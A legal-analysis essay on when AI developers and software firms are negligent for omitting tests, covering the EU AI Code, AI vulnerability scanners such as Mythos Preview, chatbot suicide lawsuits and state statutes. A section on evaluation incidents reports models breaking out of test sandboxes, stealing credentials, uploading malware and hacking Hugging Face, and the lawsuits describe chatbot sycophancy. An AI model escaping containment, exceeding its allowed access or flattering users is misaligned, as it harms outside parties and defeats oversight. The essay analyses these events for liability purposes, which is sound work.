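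A breach of Article 55 is harder to use, because the presumption covers only the kind of harm that the broken rule was meant to prevent, and Article 55 concerns large-scale dangers. The Code lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Someone injured when a model helps criminals shut down a hospital has a good argument that Article 55 was meant to prevent that harm, unlike someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice about his medicine. A court would also have to accept that Article 55 is a product safety requirement, and no court has yet decided that.

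If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the company has no product liability claim, but in Germany it could rely on section 823(2) of the Civil Code, which makes a person liable for culpably breaking a law intended to protect others. A claim under that section could cover purely financial loss, which ordinary German negligence law generally does not. The company would have to show that Article 55 protects individual victims as well as the public, which is uncertain for the same reason.

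Negligence is a more dependable route because a court can treat the Code as evidence of reasonable care without deciding whom Article 55 protects. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as "a minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations worldwide. A developer that followed the Code would have good evidence of care, though not a complete defence. If it signed the Code and then ignored a better test, it would find it difficult to argue that the test was unreasonable.

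The Code also makes part of causation easier to prove. Signatories promise not to go ahead with a model whose systemic risks they find unacceptable, which helps show that a developer would have acted on a test result. Proving that the test would have revealed the danger remains as difficult as it was for the patient in *Simmons*.

Written records may matter more than any presumption. Signatories must describe their evaluations in detail and keep those descriptions for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. They must also record their reasons for choosing a method. If a court orders disclosure, a claimant could learn whether the developer considered the new test and why it decided against using it. The blood banks' critics had to reconstruct that kind of reasoning from memos and minutes.

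### Is the duty too vague?

A developer can reasonably complain that it does not know in advance which tests the law requires. Nobody publishes an official list of state-of-the-art evaluations, new evaluations appear constantly, and the fines are large. By contrast, the employers in *Baker* had a limit of 90 decibels, which they could check with any noise meter.

The Constitutional Court considered a similar complaint in *Kalkar* and accepted that parliament could use an open phrase, because a detailed rule would soon become outdated and then protect people less well. According to a passage quoted in a pleading published by IPPNW, a doctors' group opposed to nuclear power, German administrative courts also leave scientific disagreements largely to the licensing authority.

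But the comparison supports AI developers' complaint in one respect. The reactor's operator had to obtain a licence, so it received the authority's answer before it started. An AI developer decides for itself and reports to the AI Office, which does not have to approve the model before release. The developer may learn only from an investigation that its tests were out of date.

The vagueness is still tolerable for the developers that the Code's drafters expected the duties to cover, which numbered about 5 to 15. These companies employ many of the people who invent the tests, so they can hardly claim to be unaware of a well-known published method. The Code also gives them time after they learn of a method, which the development-risk defence does not. The vagueness is harder to justify for smaller developers, and the drafters warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold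 within a few years.

Private tests are a more serious difficulty. If one developer invents an excellent evaluation and keeps it secret, competitors cannot use it, even though it may be at the forefront of research. The Code does not say that a method must be accessible, whereas the European Court of Justice added that condition to the development-risk defence in *Commission v United Kingdom*. The AI Office should apply the same condition here, except to the company that owns the test.

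The AI Office could remove much of the remaining uncertainty by publishing dated notices of important new evaluations, with a period for adopting each one. The drafters suggested something similar when they asked the Office for continuing guidance on new developments. A notice would also help a court years later, since it would fix a date by which every developer should have known about the test. But companies might treat the notices as a complete list and stop looking for better tests themselves, as employers did with the noise code.

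## AI models that find software flaws

Since April 2026, software companies have had to decide how soon to adopt a new and imperfect test, as blood banks did in 1983. The test is an AI model that checks a program's code for security flaws. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a company is negligent for not using one, but several existing laws could support such a claim.

### What the models found

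A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to crash it, steal data or take control of a computer. Programmers have long used automated tools to search for flaws. One common method, fuzzing, is to feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs and see whether it fails. An AI model can also check whether the code does what its author described in the comments.

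On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public because attackers could use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

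The results for Mozilla's Firefox browser show how quickly the test improved. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview, which led to fixes for 271 flaws in a single release, Firefox 150 (quoted in Schneier on Security, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, 2026).

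By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws they rated high-severity or critical. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. These scans found 23,019 flaws by the model's own estimate, including 6,202 serious ones. Mozilla's figure is better evidence than this estimate because Mozilla checked and repaired the flaws.

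### The view from curl

Daniel Stenberg is the founder and lead developer of curl, an open-source program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. In posts collected with *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he describes a Mythos Preview scan of about 178,000 lines of curl's code. The report of 6 May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug.

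Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. Three rival products (AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security) had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. He conceded that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find. He did not doubt the value of this kind of test, and wrote that a project that does not use AI analysers leaves attackers time to find and exploit the flaws it has missed.

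The scan also missed some flaws. By late May, the curl team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities to fix in its next release, and Mythos Preview had found one of them. The team may have known about some of the others before the scan. In October, the project fixed 22 more, including its first high-severity flaw since 2023 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). If that flaw was already in the code in May, the scan missed it.

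In November an Anthropic scanning service sent curl another 45 reports. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last was wrong, and following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's own accuracy figures. According to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), outside security firms had checked 6,376 findings by 2 November and judged 94.2% valid. But the firms count a finding as valid even if the maintainers would never fix it, for instance because an attacker could hardly reach the code. They also check the findings that look most serious first, whereas all but one of the 45 reports to curl had a low rating. Before relying on a percentage, a court would need to know how the expert defined a valid finding.

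### Finding is faster than fixing

By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported to them, according to the original figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). They had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (Simon, Silverstein and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, mistakenly gives the 97 fixes as a share of the 6,202 serious flaws, most of which were still waiting for somebody to check or report them.

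| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled, but the number still unfixed tripled. Anthropic probably misses some fixes, because projects do not always announce them. The security firm VulnCheck, which reviewed Anthropic's ledger after five months, found many discrepancies in the published data, though it called the tools "incredibly valuable".

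Too few people are available to check reports and write repairs. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In May, curl was receiving security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. Its maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July.

### Who could use the test

Few companies could use Mythos Preview at first. Stenberg signed a contract for access and waited weeks, until someone who already had access ran the scan for him. On 2 June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). A week later, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. By October, Anthropic's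 *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offered three levels of access to security professionals who qualified.

A company that Anthropic had not given access to Mythos Preview can hardly be negligent for failing to use it, but lack of access is a poor defense for using no model at all. Anthropic said in May that generally available models could find large numbers of flaws, and its customers had used one, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 in three weeks. The blood banks were in a similar position, since few could copy Stanford's test but all could have bought the hepatitis core test.

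### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Three of its duties concern flaws directly:

- A manufacturer must sell its product "without known exploitable vulnerabilities".
- It must carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of the product's security.
- It must deal with vulnerabilities "without delay", including by providing updates.

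These duties apply from 11 December 2027. The reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). A manufacturer now has 24 hours to warn the authorities after learning that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product.

The first duty covers only known flaws, so on its own it would favour a manufacturer that never looked for them. The testing duty is meant to prevent this, but the Act does not define which tests are "effective". A manufacturer could argue that fuzzing and human review are enough, since they were the normal methods when the EU passed the law. Each time an AI model finds a serious flaw that those methods missed for decades, that argument gets weaker. By December 2027, the argument will probably be untenable for a large manufacturer of widely used software.

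Fines under the Act do not compensate injured people, who would have to claim under the new product liability rules. Under those rules, a breach of the Act could lead a court to presume that the product was defective.

### "Reasonable security" in the United States

No general American statute requires companies to scan their code. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, has long treated unreasonably poor security as an unfair or deceptive business practice, which section 5 of its founding Act prohibits.

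In 2013 the FTC brought a complaint against HTC America, which sold smartphones. Flaws in software that HTC had added to the phones could have let malicious apps record a user's voice or send text messages without permission. The complaint alleged, among other things, that HTC had not tested this software for security flaws and had no proper process for receiving reports from outside researchers. HTC settled and agreed to repair the phones and accept independent security assessments for twenty years.

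The HTC case shows that the FTC may treat a failure to test as part of an unfair practice. It leaves open how soon the FTC will expect companies to use a new test, because security testing was already common in 2013 and HTC settled, so no judge examined the question.

Under the statute, a practice is unfair only if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), which concerned a hotel group whose computers hackers had broken into three times, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia called this test a cost-benefit analysis. The analysis would consider the probability and size of the harm and the cost of better security, which are the terms of Hand's formula.

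The FTC's powers do little for the victims of a breach, who cannot sue under section 5. California's privacy law lets consumers sue if a business fails to maintain reasonable security and a thief gets their unencrypted personal data as a result. Each consumer can claim between $100 and $750 per incident, before adjustments for inflation, so a breach affecting 200,000 Californians could cost the business $20 million to $150 million. Consumers do not have to prove that they lost money, which is often the hardest part of a negligence claim over a data breach.

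Simon and colleagues expect claimants to cite the availability of AI tools as evidence of what reasonable security requires. That is likely, but their suggestion that companies can no longer take weeks to patch a flaw goes too far. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. A court that required repairs within minutes would hold nearly every software developer at fault, and rushed patches can break software.

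### What financial regulators said in 2026

On 21 May the New York Department of Financial Services sent the banks and insurers it supervises two letters about AI models that find and exploit software flaws. Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* explains that the letters created no new requirements. The department asked companies to update their risk assessments and consider whether they needed to detect and repair flaws faster. Its rules already require companies to fix vulnerabilities promptly and to revise their risk assessments when technology materially changes the risk.

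The letters may still matter in enforcement. Sidley notes that the department has cited earlier letters in its settlements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) predicts that examiners will ask whether a company has shortened its repair deadlines and how it tests AI-written code.

The OCC, the federal regulator of national banks, was less specific. Its spring *Semiannual Risk Perspective* (2026) warned that AI speeds up the discovery and exploitation of flaws, recommended prompt patching, and added that understanding the new AI security tools "can be important" for managing risk. The report states that it does not set policy.

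After the New York letters, a bank might have no excuse for not knowing of the danger, just as the shipyards in *Thompson* had none after the noise booklet. The letters are much weaker evidence that a bank had to run an AI model on its own code, because both law firms describe them as mainly about faster repair, oversight of suppliers and monitoring.

### Would a court require a scan?

The fee for even a thorough scan is modest for a large company. After their free credits ran out, participants paid $25 for each million tokens (fragments of words) that Mythos Preview read. If curl's 660,000 words of code come to two million tokens, one complete reading costs $50. A thorough scan would take many readings, and the model's output costs five times as much per token, but staff time still costs far more.

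Suppose flaws in a company's software give attackers a 5% chance each year of causing $20 million of harm, an expected annual loss of $1 million. Scanning costs $20,000 in fees, and checking the reports and making repairs costs another $180,000. To justify the $200,000 total, the scan has to find flaws responsible for at least 20% of the risk if the company repairs them all before an attack, or 40% if it repairs only half in time.

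The share of all flaws that a scan finds may understate its value, because attackers use AI models too. In May, Google identified the first known attacker to exploit an unpublished flaw with a technique that AI had developed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A defender's model is especially likely to find the flaws that an attacker's model would find, and a company most needs to fix those. The blood tests lacked this advantage, because whom a virus infects does not depend on what a test can detect.

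Trade practice also points towards a duty. The largest software makers scan with AI, and so do some projects with hardly any money. A judge could call the rest too slack, as Hand called the owners of tugs without radios. Epoch AI attributes part of the 2026 rise in published flaws from 21 major organisations to easier discovery. This suggests that scanning with AI is spreading, though outside researchers find many of those flaws.

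The date when the duty begins is harder to fix. In early April, few people outside the leading AI companies could have known how good the newest model was. By the end of May, outsiders had Mozilla's results, Stenberg's advice and several products to choose from. A software company should need less time than the eleven months that Mr Justice Burton allowed the blood services. It can start a scan within days, although it needs longer to organise people to deal with the results. For a large company with widely used software, late 2026 is a reasonable date.

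A claimant would also have to prove that a scan would have found the flaw that caused the harm. The patient in *Simmons* lost on this point, but software leaves better evidence. Developers usually keep every old version of their code, so an expert can run the scan the developer omitted. If a model available at the time finds the flaw in 14 of 20 attempts, it would more likely than not have found it in a single scan. The expert must not hint at where to look, and must avoid a newer model whose training data may describe the flaw. If the AI company has withdrawn the old model, the experiment may be impossible.

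### Knowing about a flaw and leaving it

A company that scans its code and ignores a flaw the scan finds is in a worse legal position than one that never scanned. The victim does not have to prove that reasonable care required an AI scan or that the scan would have found the flaw. The remaining questions are whether the company should have acted sooner and whether doing so would have prevented the harm. In Europe, selling the product with a known exploitable flaw will also break the Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027.

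Courts will have to decide when a company counts as knowing about a flaw. A company with a list of a thousand unchecked reports does not know which are real. In May, independent reviewers who had checked some of the findings the model rated serious confirmed that 90.6% were real, but agreed that only 62.4% were serious. A company with such a list therefore knows that it probably has hundreds of serious flaws, even if it cannot yet identify them. It needs a reasonable period to sort the reports, but leaving them unread would be careless.

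The industry has a customary deadline for repair. Researchers who find a flaw usually wait 90 days before publishing it, or until about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first. A court could use those 90 days as a starting point, but a flaw that attackers are already exploiting needs much faster action. A company that cannot write a patch in time can often switch off the affected feature or warn its customers, so a shortage of programmers is only a partial excuse.

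A backlog can be reasonable if the company deals with the most dangerous flaws first. Someone harmed through a flaw that looked minor and was waiting behind fifty worse ones has a weak claim. The company's best evidence would be its records of how it ranked the reports.

This stronger liability gives companies some reason not to scan, as *Baker* gave employers some reason not to investigate noise. That reason will remain at least until a court accepts that reasonable companies scan. Until then, a cautious lawyer might well advise a company to hire enough people to make the repairs before it starts looking for flaws. Waiting a month or two to hire them is sensible, but after a year it is a poor excuse for not scanning.

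### An operating-system maker, a hospital and a volunteer project

Makers of major operating systems have the weakest case for not scanning. Apple, Google and Microsoft had Mythos Preview from the start. They also have their own source code, large security teams and the ability to send repairs directly to users. Because a serious flaw could harm millions of people, even a small improvement in detection could prevent a lot of harm. Their best defence would be that they scanned and the model missed the flaw.

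Even so, an American user who lost only money would struggle to sue such a company for negligence, because courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss and software licences usually limit liability. A patient injured when a computer failed during surgery would have a better claim.

A hospital mostly runs software that other companies wrote, so it usually has no source code to check and no right to change the program. Stenberg describes a similar problem at a large American power company, which found an outdated copy of curl's library on a Windows computer and asked curl's developers to update it. The developers could not, because only whoever had built the library into an application could safely replace it. A hospital that found an old library in a medical scanner's control software would likewise have to ask the scanner's manufacturer to replace it.

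A hospital's duty of care lies mainly in knowing which programs it runs, installing updates promptly and separating vulnerable machines from the rest of its network. It may reasonably delay an update to check that it will not stop a ventilator. If the hospital writes its own software for patient records, it is in much the same position as any other developer, though with less money and expertise. A hospital that Anthropic admitted in June would find it harder to explain why it had not scanned software it wrote itself than one that had only public tools.

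Volunteer projects are the hardest case for Hand's formula. Stenberg estimates that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, so the possible harm is enormous and the formula would easily justify scanning. But the volunteers who would bear the burden of scanning give the software away. If a court made them liable for every flaw they had not looked for, many would stop publishing, and everyone who depends on their code would be worse off.

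Like the EU's new product liability rules, the Cyber Resilience Act's duties for manufacturers do not cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is responsible for that product, and can usually pay for scans and repairs more easily than the software's developers can. Projects that sell support, as curl's developers do, are less clearly exempt, because charging more than the support costs to provide can count as commercial activity.

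Few of the companies that benefit seem willing to pay. In July, curl's developers kept helping customers with support contracts but turned away everyone else's vulnerability reports. Stenberg thought this might persuade some worried commercial users to sign up, but none did. A company that ships curl in its products but neither scans it nor pays anyone to repair it would struggle to explain to a court what care it had taken.

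## Claims that AI developers tested too little or tested unsafely

Families of chatbot users who died have sued companies that sell AI models for finding mistakes, alleging that the companies released their chatbots after too little safety testing. In the summer of 2026, several developers also disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during safety tests. No American court appears to have decided yet whether an AI developer was negligent for omitting a particular test.

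### A chatbot app as a product

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character A.I., an app for talking to invented characters. He became deeply attached to one of the characters and killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the technology and rehired the founders.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused most of the defendants' request to dismiss the case before trial. A judge at that stage assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so Conway decided what Garcia could try to prove and made no finding about what the company had done.

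The defendants argued that the app was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Conway treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from its design, such as the lack of age checks or the characters' human mannerisms, and not from the ideas the characters expressed. On negligence, she held that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, so they owed a duty of care. Garcia had alleged that they knew of the risk. In 2021, Google had declined to release an earlier chatbot by the same engineers, citing its safety and fairness policies.

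Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In January 2026, Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google on undisclosed terms, so no jury considered whether the company had been careless.

Conway's distinction between design and content affects which missing tests will help a claimant. Garcia alleged that many characters insisted they were real people when a user asked. That is a design fault, and a tester could have found it in minutes by asking the same question. A complaint about one harmful reply is closer to a complaint about content, and such a reply is much harder to find by testing.

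### The week allegedly spent on GPT-4o

Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco that August. They allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought forward the May 2024 launch of the model GPT-4o to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Tech Justice Law's later *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing into one week.

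The allegation has some support outside the pleadings. Windows Central's *ChatGPT's safety guardrails allegedly loosened* describes a separate report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to rush through a new testing protocol. The Washington Post published that report in July 2024, and OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its staff. But the protocol tested for catastrophic dangers, such as whether GPT-4o could help someone make a weapon, so more weeks of testing might have revealed nothing about how the model talked to a suicidal teenager.

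The Raines' other allegation about testing helps them more. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, they claim that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts", although it had designed the model for long conversations. They rely on a document OpenAI published with its next major model, GPT-5. By their account, GPT-4o had a perfect score on single prompts about self-harm instructions but only 73.5% on conversations with several turns.

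OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In its formal answer that November, the company denied causing Adam's death. It attributed the death to misuse of ChatGPT, relied on terms that barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury that accepts these arguments might not need to decide whether the testing was adequate.

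### The later suits

In February 2026, a California judge ordered that one court handle the Raines' case and eleven similar ones. By 1 December there were 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues in these cases too that ChatGPT is a service. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that courts have split on whether social media is a service.

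The answer matters because California's product liability law is generous to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), if a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer may then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A developer with no relevant test results would struggle to prove this. In a negligence claim, by contrast, the families have to prove that the developer failed to take a precaution it should have taken.

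Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also allege that it moved from one release to the next with insufficient testing, and Iowa has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. The deception claims avoid much of the difficulty over causation, because a state can argue that OpenAI had no basis for calling its product safe and need not prove that another test would have prevented harm.

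| Case | Allegation | Ruling | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Unsafe design of an app used by children | Most claims could proceed (May 2025) | Settled in January 2026 |
| Raine and the other coordinated California cases | Rushed and unsuitable safety testing, among other faults | Order to handle the cases together (February 2026) | Pending |
| Federal case over a man who killed his mother and himself | ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him | Judge refused to dismiss or pause it (April 2026) | Allowed to continue alongside the state cases |
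| Eight states' suits | False claims of safety, insufficient testing | None reported | Filed in October 2026 |

Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge was deciding whether the federal case's overlap with the state litigation justified halting it. The ruling therefore has little bearing on whether OpenAI was negligent.

### Proving what a missing test would have found

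A family that sues a developer in negligence for not running a safety test has to show that a suitable test was available at release, that it would probably have revealed the danger, and that the developer would then have acted to prevent the death.

The pleadings point to two kinds of test: tests of long conversations and tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Both existed in some form before GPT-4o's launch on 13 May 2024. Anthropic researchers had published sycophancy tests in 2023. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers showed that a series of gradually escalating messages could lead models to abandon their safety rules, and Anthropic showed that very long prompts could do the same.

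But those April tests imitated attackers trying to defeat the safeguards. Tests that imitated a distressed teenager over many weeks seem to have been much rarer, so OpenAI can argue that no established method existed. The families can reply that such a test needed no new technology. A developer could have had psychologists write the teenager's part and another model play it. Under Hand's reasoning in the tugboat case, competitors' failure to run such a test would not matter if the test was cheap and the danger was grave.

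Whether a test would have found the danger depends partly on how many conversations it included. Suppose a model responds dangerously in one of every 200 long conversations with a suicidal user. A developer that simulates 100 such conversations has a 39% chance of seeing at least one dangerous response. The chance passes 50% with 139 conversations and reaches 92% with 500. Developers can automate these conversations, so a claimant would not have to demand an unreasonable amount of testing. But if the danger appears only after hours of conversation, isolated prompts will not reveal it, however many the developer runs.

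The test would only have to reveal a danger to users like Adam, just as the survey in *Borel* revealed a danger to insulation workers. It would not have to predict what the model said to him. An expert could run the omitted test now, but OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and the families may need a court order to examine the exact version that Adam used.

The last step creates a problem for claimants because they portray Altman as having overruled his safety team, which suggests that he might have ignored a bad test result as well. But under the English decision in *Bolitho*, a defendant who says that it would not have acted anyway must justify that inaction too. OpenAI would also be unwise to tell a jury that it would have released the model unchanged after seeing it encourage simulated teenagers to kill themselves.

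The Raines may not need to show that OpenAI failed to run a test. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's own systems tracked Adam's decline and never intervened. If the Raines prove that, the dispute is about whether OpenAI ignored a warning. However, the complaint also alleges that the company's moderation tool rated his final image as carrying no risk of self-harm, which suggests that such warnings could be unreliable.

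### Tests that reached real systems

Developers test whether a model can break into computers by giving it practice targets in a closed environment, called a sandbox. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* lists four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI) whose models did something unauthorised during such tests, and warns against treating the incidents as a single repeated failure. All the incidents were disclosed within three weeks in July and August 2026.

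Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked real systems after a "misunderstanding" with an outside evaluator, Irregular, left them connected to the internet. The models stole login details and uploaded malware, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). Meta blamed Irregular for a similar mistake. Irregular said it had fixed the problem and was writing new standards for safe testing.

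OpenAI's agent escaped its sandbox by finding a previously unknown flaw in it, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an OpenAI security engineer said in August that staff had not realised their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face announced the hack.

*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026), published by the legal website Lawfare, argues that the testing environments were faulty and that the models did not outsmart their keepers. It says years-old security standards would have prevented the failures, and suggests that Congress could require developers to report such incidents. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) had argued in July that self-serving hype about rogue AI steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

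Thallam's argument is strongest for the misconfigured tests. For more than a decade, the US government's catalogue of security controls has included blocking all network traffic that is not specifically allowed. A tester can easily check that the block works by trying to open a public website from inside the sandbox. In Hand's terms, the burden is a few minutes' work, while the probability of harm is high if someone has told a capable model to attack whatever it can reach. Omitting that check is very likely a breach of reasonable care.

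Hiring a contractor does not fully protect the developer from liability. Under American law, a company is usually not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but there are exceptions for unusually dangerous work. The developer can also be careless itself if it never confirms that the contractor has sealed the sandbox.

OpenAI has a better defence, because nobody knew about the flaw that its agent used. The flaw resembles the invisible cracks in *Roe*, but the anaesthetist in that case had no reason to suspect cracks, whereas OpenAI was testing a model's ability to find unknown flaws and had good reason to expect that it might find one in the sandbox. A careful tester would therefore use more than one barrier and watch for unexpected outgoing traffic. The unknown flaw explains how the agent got out, but does little to explain why OpenAI learned about the attack from the victim.

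Developers can object that a sealed sandbox gives worse results. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that some experts think isolation hides what models can do, and that Irregular's chief executive favours controlled access to realistic online environments. A court should count that lost information as part of the burden of isolating a model. The loss would justify connecting the model to selected systems whose owners have agreed, but not an unintended open connection.

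The developers' later precautions may also become evidence. In October, Anthropic announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. American courts generally do not let claimants use later precautions to prove negligence, but they allow them as proof that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes its feasibility.

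The main obstacle for victims may be that courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, since a hacked company's loss is usually the money it spends on investigation and repairs.

### A suit to stop development altogether

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want a judge to stop the defendants from developing or deploying new AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, a day later, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

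The claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The nonprofits do not have to prove that a developer's carelessness injured a particular person, but they cannot win damages. The statute lets a court order a business to stop a practice or return money it took, so the claim would not compensate Hugging Face or a bereaved family.

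The nonprofits also differ from the families on testing. A negligence claimant argues a better test was available and would have prevented the harm. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits allege that no reliable method of controlling these systems exists, so a developer could run every known test and still be acting unlawfully. This is close to the strictest *Kalkar* level, which rules out an activity that nobody can yet make safe. California's legislature has not adopted that rule for AI, and a judge may be reluctant to create it under a general statute on business practices.

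Much of their evidence would nevertheless be useful in a negligence case. They quote executives' warnings of catastrophe and a statement in Anthropic's November share registration document that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A developer that has published such warnings would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

The nonprofits must first show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private claimants under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it did not spend that time on the lawsuit.

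## Statutes and proposals that would define reasonable testing of AI

While courts decide what AI developers owed the people suing them, American legislatures have begun to regulate testing. Their laws mostly let developers choose which tests to run. Scholars and advocacy groups have proposed other rules, which differ most in how they treat a test that appears after a model's release.

### From a duty of care to a duty to publish

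SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, came closest to making inadequate testing unlawful in itself. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. Their developers would have had to assess each model before release, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care against "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million of damage. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.

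The bill let the state's attorney general sue but gave injured people no new claim. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered whether the developer's safety protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of similar developers. The bill made this comparison "relevant but not conclusive", which is roughly the weight Hand gave to custom in the tugboat case.

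Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53, in force since January 2026, as a milder successor. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors and incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". It must follow that framework and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. The law sets no minimum quality for the tests, so a developer can comply with weak tests if those are the tests its framework promises.

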